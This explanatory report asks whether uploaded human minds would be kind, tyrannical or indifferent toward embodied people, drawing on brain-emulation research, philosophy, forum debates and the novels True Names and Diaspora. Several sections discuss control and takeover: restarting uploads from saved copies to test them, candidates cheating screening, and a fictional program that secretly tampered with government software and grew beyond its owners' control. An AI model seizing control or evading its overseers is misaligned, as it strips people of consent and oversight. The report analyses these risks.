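# Would uploaded minds be benevolent, tyrannical or indifferent toward embodied humans?

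## What uploaded minds are and how they could relate to embodied humans

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think, remember and choose as that person would. Some authors call it an "em", others a "Copy". No such program exists, but philosophers, economists and novelists have argued for decades about how uploads would behave. Part of that argument is about how uploads would treat embodied humans, the people who still live in biological bodies. Uploads might look after them, rule them or ignore them.

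People also ask whether artificial intelligence or aliens would be benevolent, tyrannical or indifferent toward humans. An upload differs from both because it starts out as a human being, with childhood memories, living relatives and the opinions it held before the scan. The disagreement is over how much that starting point would still matter later.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The proposed technique for uploading a mind is whole brain emulation, which means modelling a brain in enough detail that the model behaves as the brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three tasks. Researchers first record the activity of the living brain to learn how its neurons fire. They then map which neuron connects to which, and through what kind of synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another). Finally,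 they build a computer model from the map, tune it until it reproduces the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body so that it can sense and move.

They also distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means that work, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the system's internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative is therefore not an upload, and its remarks about living people don't indicate how an upload would feel about them.

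Mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroys it. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them under an electron microscope. Methods that leave the subject unharmed, such as fMRI and EEG, cannot pick out single neurons. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) reports a widespread view that destructive uploading will come first. He also describes gradual uploading, in which tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time, and non-destructive uploading, which would copy the brain and leave it intact. He saw no technology on the horizon for non-destructive uploading.

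The method of uploading matters for relations between uploads and humans, because a non-destructive scan leaves both the original person and the upload with a claim to the same life. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave. He finds it natural to say that DigiDave has some rights but that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends. DigiDave may disagree, since he remembers buying the house, so the first embodied human an upload has to reach an agreement with could be its own original.

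### Where the science stands in 2026

In September 2026, neuroscientists published the wiring of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, more than 166,000 neurons across the brain and nerve cord, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reported. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished map of its kind for a male fly. A map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, dates from 2024.

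Running a brain is a further step. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the project lead of the 2025 report, describes a Berkeley group's model based on the complete wiring of the fly brain. When the group fed artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The startup Eon Systems has since claimed to have connected a fly brain emulation to a virtual body that walks and grooms itself. The company had not released that part of the work when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covered the claim, and a neurobiologist quoted in Vedomosti's *Ученые создали цифровую копию мозга насекомого* (2026) objected that the model's neurons were simplified.

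For the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, researchers have only a wiring diagram of part of the visual cortex and models of one column of it. (The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, puts the column model at 230,000 neurons; Asimov Press gives 50,000.) No one has emulated a human brain. The closest attempt is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of synapses. The model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

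The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away" and full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away. This is an informed guess from people who work on the problem and want it funded. Cost forecasts have fallen quickly. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that a full map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and billions of dollars; the Asimov Press essay now describes a path to one in about five years for $100 million.

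Mapping a brain's wiring is easier than capturing how it behaves, though. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and most models still leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. Which biological details a faithful copy needs is still unknown, and the answer could make uploading possible much sooner or much later than expected.

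### Copying, speed, editing and hardware

Four properties of software turn the upload from a curiosity into a possible problem for its neighbours.

An upload is a file, so anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies of it. All the running copies descended from one scanned person form a copy-clan. They begin with the same memories and loyalties and drift apart as their experiences differ. A copy-clan with enough machines could add a thousand adults in an afternoon, while embodied humans need about two decades to raise one. This difference in speed matters for elections and armies as much as for wages, which is where the economist Robin Hanson starts his account of an economy of uploads. The choice of whom to scan first also matters, because a large population could inherit one person's prejudices.

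Speed is the property with the strangest consequences, and the arithmetic is short. The speed-up factor is the number of subjective seconds an upload lives through in one second of outside time:

subjective time = speed-up factor × outside time

At a factor of 1,000, one outside day is 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. A sentence that takes an embodied person ten seconds to speak lasts nearly three subjective hours. If a parliament takes six months to pass a law about uploads, they wait 500 subjective years. An upload can slow down for a conversation, but it then falls behind everyone who does not. Such speeds are not close. The Fudan model ran 120 times slower than real time, so reaching a factor of 1,000 on a model of that size would take a 120,000-fold improvement, and a faithful model would need even more computation.

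An upload, its owner or a thief could directly edit the upload's memories, moods or motives. An owner could make the upload more obedient. An upload could reduce its own guilt if it found the feeling a nuisance, or could just as well strengthen a sympathy that it felt fading. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that speed and self-editing together would leave an uploaded human both very powerful and cut off from humanity.

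The last property ties uploads to the physical world. Even a mind living in a simulation needs a building, electricity and someone to replace its failed drives. The Allen Institute expects one human emulation to require something like an entire data centre. Early uploads would therefore depend on whoever owns the site and the power line, presumably embodied humans. This gives humans power over uploads, and gives uploads a reason to want to end it. The two populations would also draw on the same land and energy. Thinking faster doesn't speed up construction or shipping. For an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human brain, a spare part on a twelve-hour flight would take 500 subjective days to arrive.

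### Benevolence, tyranny and indifference

In this report, benevolence means caring about embodied humans for their own sake and acting on that care while respecting their choices. Tyranny means ruling them without their consent, whether cruelly or for their supposed good. An upload who governs a city with real affection for its people, keeps everyone fed and runs excellent hospitals is still a tyrant if it never asked the residents whether they want to be governed. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters will find the label unfair. But if benevolence didn't require respecting people's choices, every well-meaning despot would count as benevolent, and the people living under a despot usually see a difference between the two.

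Tyranny also requires power. An upload that hates embodied humans but runs on a sealed machine with no network connection is not a tyrant, because it rules nobody. It is not indifferent either, because it thinks about humans a great deal. Connecting it to a network might be enough to make it a tyrant.

Indifference means giving embodied humans little or no weight, so that uploads leave them alone or harm them only as a side effect. This harm can be as severe as harm from an enemy. Suppose a copy-clan wants more computers and the cheapest site is a valley with a town in it. The clan might destroy the town to clear the site, even though it has no grudge against the residents.

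The valley case shows why uploads' attitudes toward embodied humans must be distinguished from the outcomes for those humans. The outcomes also depend on how much power uploads have and whether the two groups want the same things. Indifferent uploads with their own energy supply in orbit might never trouble anyone, while benevolent ones with bad judgment could do enormous damage. Uploads may also differ in their attitudes. If most were kind but one clan with a large share of the hardware was not, embodied humans could still be in danger.

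Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for humans in a world with minds far beyond their own, whether uploaded or artificial: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means having little or no contact with those minds, inferiority means sharing a world with them as the lesser party, and integration means joining them by enhancing or uploading oneself. Benevolence, tyranny and indifference can each lead to any of these outcomes, though not equally easily.

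| | Benevolent uploads | Tyrannical uploads | Indifferent uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Only through a mistake | To remove a threat | As a side effect of taking land or energy |
| Isolation | Because humans asked for it | As confinement | Because uploads lost interest |
| Inferiority | Protection that humans can refuse | The usual form of tyranny | Life at the margins of an upload economy |
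| Integration | An offer | Compulsory uploading | Open to those who can pay |

Chalmers prefers integration. He thinks many people would see isolation as rejecting progress, and he doubts that inferiority is workable when one side runs so much faster, although he allows that it might be more attractive if the greater minds valued human happiness above everything. Integration is an awkward answer to the question of how uploads would treat embodied humans, because it improves their lot by ending their embodiment and so doesn't help those who want to stay embodied.

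### The assumption that uploads are conscious

Everything above assumes that uploads think and feel as people do, which philosophers dispute. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever it is made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. In his main argument, he imagines replacing a brain's neurons one by one with perfect electronic substitutes, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished along the way, it would either disappear when a single tiny part was replaced or fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing was different. He finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain. The argument is good for perfect substitutes but weaker for a rough copy that lacks some of the brain's chemistry.

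The assumption that uploads are conscious is only for the sake of argument. A faithful emulation would act as the person would have acted whether or not it felt anything, so an unconscious upload could still run a police force or clear a valley. Its kindness would lie only in how it acted. On most views it would also have no well-being to weigh against that of humans, which would remove the main moral reason for ever putting humans' interests second. If uploads are not conscious, people who accepted integration by destructive uploading would have died. Chalmers would hesitate to undergo the procedure even if uploads are conscious, because he is unsure that the upload would be him.

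### What stories can and cannot show

With no uploads to observe, people reason about them partly from novels and films. Yudkowsky (2007) warned against this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, mainly because stories don't come with probabilities. A forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest, while a novelist has to choose one sequence of events and fill in the details. Each added detail makes the sequence less likely but tends to make it feel more convincing. Viewers treat a film as a historical case, something that happened once and could happen again, even though they don't take it as a prophecy. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who have seen a few of the Borg, the cold machine-human hybrids of *Star Trek*, and so expect anyone with a brain-computer interface to be heartless.

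A story can still test whether a mechanism is coherent. A novelist who spends three hundred pages on the claim that fast uploads would lose touch with their families has to decide who pays for the computers, what an uploaded daughter does during the three hours her father's sentence seems to last, and why no upload slows down. If the plot works only because the uploads forget to guard their power supply, the argument behind it probably has the same flaw. If the plot works without such an oversight, the mechanism is at least coherent.

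A story's coherence doesn't show how likely its events are, and the mix of kind and cruel uploads in fiction mostly reflects what makes a good plot. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that films hardly ever show humankind going extinct suddenly and without a successor, since that would be dull to watch. Fiction presumably favours tyrants over indifferent uploads for the same reason, because a tyrant gives the hero someone to fight.

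## The argument that uploads would be kind because they keep human values

People who expect uploads to be kind mostly reason from where uploads come from. Last week the upload was a person with a body, and that person had no wish to hurt anyone. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A faithful copy of a person keeps that person's basic values.
2. Most people care about other people.
3. So most uploads would care about embodied humans.

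The claim that a copy keeps its source's values is close to true by definition, since a faithful emulation chooses as its source would have, and people's choices are a large part of what we mean by their values. If Maria sends money to flood victims every spring, a program that reproduces her brain should do so too, at least at first. *Digital people could make AI safer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the modest conclusion that we can trust the judgement of digital people as much as we trust any humans. This is reassuring only to the extent that we would trust a human who had an upload's powers.

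Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that most uploads would be kind, because some people may be copied far more than others. Suppose researchers scan 1,000 people, of whom 990 are kind. One of the other ten makes a million copies of himself, and nobody else makes more than a hundred. At least nine in ten uploads are then copies of one unkind man. The argument also assumes that an upload will keep seeing embodied humans as people like itself.

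### The same values in new circumstances

Chalmers gave a careful version of the argument in 2010. He expected emulations to have the same basic values as their human sources, and he thought a world of such minds would broadly conform to human values. They would inherit our faults too, but we understand those faults. He saw good reasons, based on human self-interest, to prefer emulation to designing a mind from scratch. He was less sure that emulation was morally preferable, since someone might prefer to create an objectively better species.

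Chalmers's qualification is that emulations and embodied humans could share basic values but derive different values from them. Both might wish to stay alive, he wrote, and this wish could lead emulations to value emulations more highly than other people do. Maria's wish to live gave her a reason to care about clean water and ambulances before the scan, and gives her a reason to care about power stations and spare drives after it. If a drought forces her city to choose between cooling the data centre and supplying the suburbs, she may well vote for the data centre without any change in her basic values. Chalmers expected such differences to grow if designers made many emulations of one person or adjusted an emulation's values after starting it up.

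Uploads may also become more intelligent, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that would change their values. David Hume held that reason doesn't dictate what anyone should want, so a mind could become far more intelligent and keep the same aims. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, the argument from inheritance is hardly needed, because enough enhancement would improve even a cruel person. Chalmers leans toward Hume. On Hume's view, a kind person can become more intelligent and stay kind, but greater intelligence won't make a cruel person kind, so how uploads behave depends heavily on who is scanned.

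### The 2010 debate about building uploads first

In 2010, many members of the forum LessWrong feared that someone would build an artificial intelligence with no regard for human life. One member used the argument about human values to propose a strategy of working on uploads first. The member argued that humanity already has plenty of fairly stable and sane minds, and that speeding some of them up looked easier than writing a trustworthy mind from scratch.

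Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, replied that people at the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which both studied such risks, agreed that it would probably be safer for emulations to arrive before AI designed from scratch. He added that further analysis might change this judgement. He also didn't think it settled whether anyone should try to speed up uploading, because the necessary brain research might speed up AI too.

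The main attraction was that human psychology is familiar. Doctors, employers and historians know a good deal about how people behave and how they go wrong. Nobody knows as much about an AI design that doesn't exist yet, so forecasts of its behavior have to allow for almost anything. Shulman's colleague Anna Salamon made a similar point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on their joint work. She called emulations a relatively known quantity and said they "have our values", but showed a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the downsides.

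Another reason was that emulation seemed to be all or nothing. A company designing an AI can skimp on safety and still have a product that works, but one participant argued that an emulation that works at all must already be close to the original person, motives included. The participant allowed for some "brain damage" in the copying but expected it to matter less than the shortcuts available to AI designers.

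*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, gives reason to doubt that uploads would keep human values. A working emulation needs rules for how neurons fire from moment to moment and how synapses change over hours and days, and scientists understand only the first fairly well. The memo predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for synaptic change would remain coherent but would probably diverge from the original much as people change under long exposure to a drug, still recognisable but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. If so, a copy could reason and talk well even though its feelings toward other people had gone wrong. A company under pressure to finish might miss the fault, or sell the copy despite knowing about it.

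The member who opened the debate also argued that uploads could check one another. Among 1,000 uploaded engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people, a few might turn out to be sociopaths, but the rest could stop them. This only works if the thousand are different people, since copies of one person would probably all be tempted by the same scheme. The 2026 memo puts one emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so the thousand would cost $20 million to $80 million an hour. The first group of uploads could therefore be much smaller, with fewer people to restrain a bad one.

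Salamon described a different kind of check, in which the people running an upload save a copy of it, test how it behaves in some situation, then restart it from the copy and test it again. Because the upload would not remember earlier tests, they could learn more about its character than anyone can learn about an ordinary colleague. They could also confine it to a narrow role and restart it whenever its aims shifted. She compared this to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates can always be watched, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out. Such treatment might also make the upload less kind, since it would have a grievance against its keepers if it learned what they had done.

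The opening post conceded that if things went wrong, uploads might cause more suffering than a badly designed AI. An AI built to maximise the number of paperclips has no interest in torturing anyone, while some humans enjoy cruelty. The familiar psychology that makes an upload easier to predict can also include spite.

The 2026 memo argues that the safety case for emulations is weak and that it is unclear whether they would deserve more trust than AI. It addresses whether uploads could reduce the danger while others build very advanced AI, which is a narrower question than whether uploads would be kind. It also predicts that such AI will arrive well before emulation is ready. The 2010 comparison was limited too, because an upload could be safer than an AI of unknown character and still be dangerous to live beside.

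### Choosing whom to upload first

If uploads keep human values, one option is to upload good people. Supporters would choose the first uploads very carefully and set rules before running any of them. A clan of a million copies of someone patient and fair would presumably start out patient and fair.

Without deliberate screening for kindness, the first uploads would be selected for other qualities. The early methods will probably destroy the brain and may well fail, so the volunteers are likely to be dying or unusually willing to take risks. They may also be rich. The 2010 proposal included business people on the grounds that somebody has to fund the research. Whoever pays will want a say in the choice, and a government might prefer a loyal officer to a gentle one, even though loyalty to an owner doesn't imply caring about embodied humans in general.

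Screening would help somewhat. Suppose 3 percent of candidates lack a conscience and a test catches nine in ten of them. The chance of choosing such a person as the single first upload would fall from 3 percent to roughly 0.3 percent. That risk would be low for hiring a bank clerk, but it is worrying when the chosen mind may found a population. The figures also assume that candidates can't cheat, though a clever and ruthless person would have a strong motive to prepare for the test. Even an honest candidate's record shows only how she behaved with ordinary power, among people who could say no to her.

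Salamon's repeated tests could reveal more, because the testers could offer an upload what looks like a real chance to seize control and watch what it does. But they could run these tests only after the scan. If the upload failed, they would be afraid to keep running it, and they would have no right to delete it because it would be a conscious person.

Some people would rather upload a large and varied group than search for one exceptionally good person. A group can correct a member who goes badly astray, and its members needn't all be admirable, as long as their faults differ. Nobody has to decide what a good person is, either. But if the first data centre can run only three people, somebody has to choose them.

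### Family, rarity, gratitude and habit

Uploads might also have motives other than general sympathy for treating humans well. The psychologist Lucius Caviola described several in 2025, when writing about digital minds that want to run their own lives, a group that includes uploads.

One human value that uploads might keep is family feeling. Digital minds might care for humanity as their ancestors, much as people spend a great deal on looking after their grandparents. In the first generation, an upload's own mother may still be alive. But an upload that would do anything for its mother may feel little for a stranger, and making a thousand copies of it would multiply the devotion to that same mother without extending it to her neighbour. The feeling might also weaken with time, since a very fast upload would experience years between daily calls to its mother.

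Caviola also suggests that digital minds might value humanity as people value a rare species. Many people would be glad to see woolly mammoths again, even at some expense. This attitude could keep humans from extinction, but conservationists decide how many animals to keep and where, and the animals have no say. Uploads who treated humans the same way would be tyrants, even if they meant well.

Respect for one's makers fits an AI better than an upload like Maria, whom nobody designed. An upload might be grateful to the technicians who scanned her and the taxpayers who paid for the scan, or resentful if they then put her to work without wages. Caviola also has in mind a broader policy of cooperation, which digital minds might follow even when humans had little to offer in return.

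Habit may be more reliable than any of these. Caviola compares humans to a royal family. Citizens have the power to abolish the monarchy, but they continue to respect the family because the monarchy is part of a system they accept. An upload would start with decades of practice in paying bills and respecting other people's property. It could keep these habits without loving anyone, but they depend on the system lasting.

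Caviola doesn't claim that these motives would prevail. Uploads might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, and he thinks a large enough gap could lead even minds with ordinary human morals to sacrifice humans.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

All of these motives might be weak and still suffice, if treating humans well were cheap enough. Consider a very advanced society of uploads that surrounds the Sun with collectors and uses all of its light. To spare the Earth, it has to leave a gap so that sunlight still reaches the planet. The Earth catches light over a disc of radius *R*, while at the Earth's distance *d* the Sun's light is spread over a whole sphere, so the share of the light that must pass through the gap is

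*f* = π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

With *R* about 6.4 million metres and *d* about 150 billion metres, *f* is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Over a year, the uploads would give up as much energy as the Sun produces in a seventieth of a second. The same share of a household's $50,000 annual budget would be about two thousandths of a cent.

Let *w* be the value uploads place on sparing the Earth, as a fraction of the value of everything they could do with the Sun's full output. If the value of what they can do rises in proportion to the energy they have, they should spare the Earth whenever *w* is greater than *f*. They could rank humans below almost everything else they care about and still leave the gap.

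In 2024 Yudkowsky attacked a cruder version of this argument, which claims that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to spend it on you rather than on something else. In the same way, a mind with no interest in humans has *w* = 0, and it would not spare the Earth however little it gave up by doing so.

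Yudkowsky's argument is right about minds that care nothing for us, which are the kind he was writing about. It is weaker against uploads, because they start with *w* above zero. One reader replying to Yudkowsky estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Another pointed out that such money goes to causes the giver already cares about, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame. An alien mind has no particular reason to choose humanity as its cause, but uploads have parents, home towns and old friends on Earth. Humans would also be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which most people find harder to refuse than a request for a gift.

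But sparing the Earth is a tiny sacrifice only if sunlight is what the uploads are short of. If they want matter to build with, the Earth makes up about one part in 450 of the mass of the planets, which is some five million times its share of the Sun's light. Most of the rest is in the gas giants, and the Earth holds about half the material in the four rocky planets. The sacrifice is also far larger early on. Uploads who haven't yet left the Earth would be competing with humans for the only land and power stations available, so being kind would be hardest for them long before they could spare the planet and give up little.

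Uploads that wanted to save energy might also find a way to be kind that uses less of it. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts. That is around two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, and some 200,000 times less than the light that falls on the Earth, though growing food from light would use up much of the saving. Uploads who cared only that humans survived could move everyone into sealed habitats and take the planet. A small *w* may therefore be enough to keep people alive without giving them the lives they would have chosen. Human minds also come with other small preferences, including a taste for power over others, and uploads could likewise satisfy those with a tiny share of their resources.

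A commenter on *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about dismantling the Sun, thinks a society with even modest respect for human rights would probably never do it, because most people would want to keep living on Earth in their bodies and many would want to have children there. This argument is somewhat persuasive as long as those people's votes can affect the decision. If uploads outnumber them, the argument again depends on the uploads' sympathy.

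### Having human values and valuing other humans

The argument so far has assumed that most people care about other people. In *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on ethics and AI, Roger Dearnaley (2023) thinks that readers slide from "uploads have human values" to "uploads want what is good for humans", which he calls a dangerous mistake. Stalin had human values. He wanted security, admiration and obedience, as many people do, and Soviet citizens died as a result. Two people who want the same house quarrel because their desires are identical. Dearnaley observes that wanting someone else's good as one wants one's own is unusual enough to have its own name, love.

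As evidence, he points out that societies need locks and police, and that hardly any autocrats have served their citizens well. He admits that autocrats may be a biased sample of humanity. They may have been ruthless before they took power, or power may have changed them. Psychologists' experiments on power and empathy are somewhat relevant to the second possibility.

Dearnaley also grants part of what the argument needs when he writes that people generally have a working conscience and a sense of fairness, apart from the few percent who are sociopaths. He treats this as common knowledge and gives no measurements. The use of locks doesn't contradict it, because a street would need them even if only one passer-by in a hundred would steal.

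"Caring about other people" could mean that someone wouldn't let a stranger die to save a trivial sum. Most people probably meet that standard, and it's all that the sunlight argument requires. It could also mean that someone would give up a good deal for strangers, year after year, when nobody could force them to. Far fewer people meet that standard, and uploads would have to meet it while still competing with embodied humans for the same land. Benevolence also requires respect for other people's choices, which caring about them doesn't guarantee. Dearnaley fears that even a very moral person, given superhuman abilities, would be in danger of becoming an autocrat who managed everyone's life in detail.

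### How far kind people's values diverge

Writers on AI risk often warn that a mind whose values differ slightly from ours could produce a terrible future if it pursued them with enough power. Two goals that agree in ordinary life may diverge at extremes, because a very powerful mind can reach outcomes that nobody considered when the goals seemed to match. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks why this warning should apply to machines but not to people, even good ones, since people's values also differ from one another.

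He borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines share the same track through San Francisco, so a passenger going a few stops can take any of them, but the lines end in towns far apart. Moral outlooks overlap in a similar way, since giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under nearly all of them. Suppose two uploads both give to hospitals, one to maximize happiness and the other to minimize suffering. While they have ordinary salaries, their giving would look the same to patients. If each had a solar system, the first might fill it with blissful minds, while the second might prefer it empty. Neither plan has an obvious place for embodied people with ordinary troubles.

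The claim that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough is, in Carlsmith's view, a strong and convenient one that nobody has yet defended. He also notes that much of what people want is for themselves, their families and their communities. Those wants conflict from the start, even without philosophical disagreement.

He still thinks a great many humans, given enormous power, would do far better than an AI that turned the world into paperclips, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a good place to live. This is a judgement, but common experience gives it some support. If small differences in values were enough to ruin the future, each generation would have reason to dread the next, since children never share their parents' values exactly. Most parents don't feel that dread, partly because no single child gets to redesign the world. Similarly, an upload that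 wanted an empty solar system would have to persuade the others if there were many uploads with different ideals and roughly equal power, but not if it had become far more powerful than all the rest.

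## Stories of uploads who protect humans

Several novelists have imagined kind software minds with far more power than the people around them. Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) ends with an old woman moving her mind into the world's computer network, where soon nobody will be able to stop her. Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) and Dennis E. Taylor's Bobiverse novels (2016 onward) spread the power among many minds. In all three authors' stories, software minds help people who still live in bodies, but the stories differ on why the minds help and how much say the people get.

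### *True Names* and the refusal to rule

Roger Pollack writes interactive novels and, under the name Mr. Slippery, breaks into computer systems with a circle of hackers. Federal agents identify him and force him to hunt the Mailman, an unknown intruder who has been rewriting the programs the government uses to allocate resources and plan strategy. Pollack and Erythrina, a more gifted member of the circle, fight the intruder by taking over more and more of the world's computers, and their minds expand as they do. When they win, they control every connected processor on Earth and in nearby space.

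They consider keeping the power. Erythrina has already run simulations, which show that they would have to destroy four to six major cities to subdue the military units outside their control, and would then need a secret police. She decides they would be worse than the government they replaced. Both give it up, although this means losing most of their new intelligence and trusting a government that has just been trying to kill Pollack.

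This is the best evidence of her character in the story, but both of them refuse because of the harm it would do. Pollack says that a lot of people would have to die. Neither says that it would be wrong to rule people without their consent even if nobody died. The Mailman had already shown that a takeover could be quiet. When investigators compared the older departments' programs with paper copies, they found that he had tampered with about 30 percent of the programs, and nobody had noticed for at least a year. An upload who could take control like that without destroying cities would not have the same reason to refuse.

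Ten weeks later another hacker tells Pollack that something like the Mailman is active again and that its style reminds him of Erythrina. Pollack remembers that she was oddly slow to give up her power. He travels to her apartment in Providence with a pistol and finds Debby Charteris, a frail woman who has had one stroke and expects another. She tells him the Mailman was a security program that the National Security Agency abandoned about ten years earlier, and that a forgotten copy kept growing. She has adapted its core to take on a human personality. Each time she goes online she transfers a little more of herself into it, and she expects to carry on after her body dies.

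Pollack trusts her largely because of what she does in that room. She admits that she lied to him and that she is, in a way, what he feared. She tells him that he could probably still stop her, and waits for him to decide. The confession is less risky than it looks, because she knows that three young building guards took his pistol before he reached her door. She is also feeding a fake conversation to the agents who bugged the apartment, so only Pollack will hear what she says. He is her friend, and he is already upset to find her old and ill.

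He accepts, in effect for everyone, since the rest of humanity doesn't know there is anything to decide. He reflects that every race must reach a point where its future depends on the goodwill of one or two people, and he thanks God that it was her. The idea that she will become a guardian angel is also his. Her own stated purpose is to outlive her body, and the closest she comes to promising protection is to say that the two of them can deal with leftover copies of the Mailman. The historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, likewise describes her as copying herself to live forever.

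Abbate points out that artificial intelligence is both the villain of the novella and its great hope. The same program fills both roles. The agency's researchers designed it to grow in power on its own and to protect the system whatever its operators did, and Erythrina thinks it was about to protect the system from its owners. She is sure that the program will be "truly me" once it has her personality. The argument that uploads would be kind because they keep human values depends on the copy being faithful, and she is copying her personality into software built to take control. If some of that drive survived under her memories, she might not notice it, and Pollack would have no way to check.

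For now, Erythrina's slowness limits what she can do. The Mailman took hours of processing to sustain seconds of self-awareness. If one subjective second takes her an hour, she runs at 1/3,600 of human speed and has less than two and a half hours of conscious thought a year. Embodied humans would have plenty of time to organise against a guardian that slow, although the simpler programs under its command could still react at once. But Erythrina means to design faster processors, so this protection won't last.

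Vinge was less trusting when he wrote about the real future. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he worried that using machines to amplify individual people's intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution had taught humans to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much kinder, which is close to the opposite of the inherited-values argument. He also doubted that a mind could grow without limit and still feel much for the person it had been. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), he compared the self to a thimble of dark dye emptied into a bathtub, then a swimming pool and finally the Atlantic. On that view, Erythrina could deserve Pollack's trust for decades and still lose her goodwill during the millennia she has ahead of her when the novella ends.

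### *Diaspora* and help that people can refuse

In Egan's novel, most humans in 2975 exist only as software in underground computer cities called polises. A few "fleshers" still live in biological bodies on the Earth's surface. An observer on the Moon discovers that two neutron stars are colliding. According to Kirkus Reviews, the resulting burst of gamma rays will destroy the atmosphere and make flesher life impossible. Two citizens of one polis, Yatima and Inoshiro, borrow abandoned robot bodies and go to warn the fleshers, including Orlando and Liana, whom they met on an earlier visit. They can also offer to save the fleshers by uploading them with a technology called the Introdus, though it destroys the body.

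Yatima is not an upload. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, the polises hold copies of billions of human personalities, but Yatima grew from random mutations of a "mind seed", a sort of software embryo, and so did not inherit anyone's conscience or childhood memories. If Yatima cares what happens to the fleshers, it must be because Yatima grew up in a society descended from humans and has met some fleshers. Egan's story therefore gives little support to the claim that scanning a person preserves their kindness, though it does make it plausible that upbringing and acquaintance could produce kindness without a scan.

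Many fleshers refuse the offer, and some suspect that the warning is a trick to get them into the polises. Their suspicion is reasonable, because someone trying to convert them by fraud would tell the same story. Strangers in borrowed bodies tell the fleshers that a disaster from the sky will soon kill them, cite evidence from instruments on the Moon, and offer to save them by destroying their bodies and turning them into software.

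After the refusals, every choice Yatima has seems wrong. Yatima can scan people against their will, which would be tyranny, or respect their refusal and leave them to die.

One argument for scanning the fleshers by force is that many of them are refusing because of a mistake. John Stuart Mill thought it right to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there was no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, a flesher who thinks there will be no burst doesn't want to die in one. But the fleshers have been warned, and Mill would have let a man who knew the danger decide for himself. Scanning is also much more drastic than holding a man back from a bridge, because a scanned flesher loses his body for good and may doubt that the copy is him at all. Some fleshers would presumably refuse even if they believed everything they were told about the neutron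 stars. Forcing the whole population would override them too, and nobody could quickly tell them from the ones who were simply misinformed.

Some fleshers can't be asked whether they want to be uploaded. A critic in The New Atlantis notes that the fleshers have altered themselves genetically, and that one group, the "dream apes", has chosen to give up speech. Nobody can explain a gamma-ray burst to them or ask for their consent. If the polises never upload anyone without consent, every dream ape dies. Making an exception for those who can't answer would mean deciding for people whose way of life suggests that they would hate living in a computer.

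Orlando is eventually uploaded. According to the chapter notes in Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, he is fatally injured in the storm that follows the burst, and Yatima scans him, which kills what is left of his body. Even if he clearly agreed, his consent would be weak, since his only alternative is death. Still, most people wouldn't blame Yatima, just as they don't blame a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient.

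Failing to save the others also affects the rescuers. According to Reboil, Inoshiro adopts Buddhism in the following chapter and permanently loses the will to strive. A rescuer who edits their own motives may avoid grieving over the dead, but the same change could remove any wish to help the next people in danger.

The citizens of the polises give up very little to help. They don't want the Earth's surface, and the robot bodies were lying unused. Even a slight concern for the fleshers should be enough to make them help, by the reasoning about sunlight in the previous section, and it is. Yet people still die, because accepting the help means giving up their bodies on the word of visitors they have little reason to trust. Egan's earlier novel *Permutation City* has uploads with much less interest in embodied people.

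### The Bobiverse and one man's kindness

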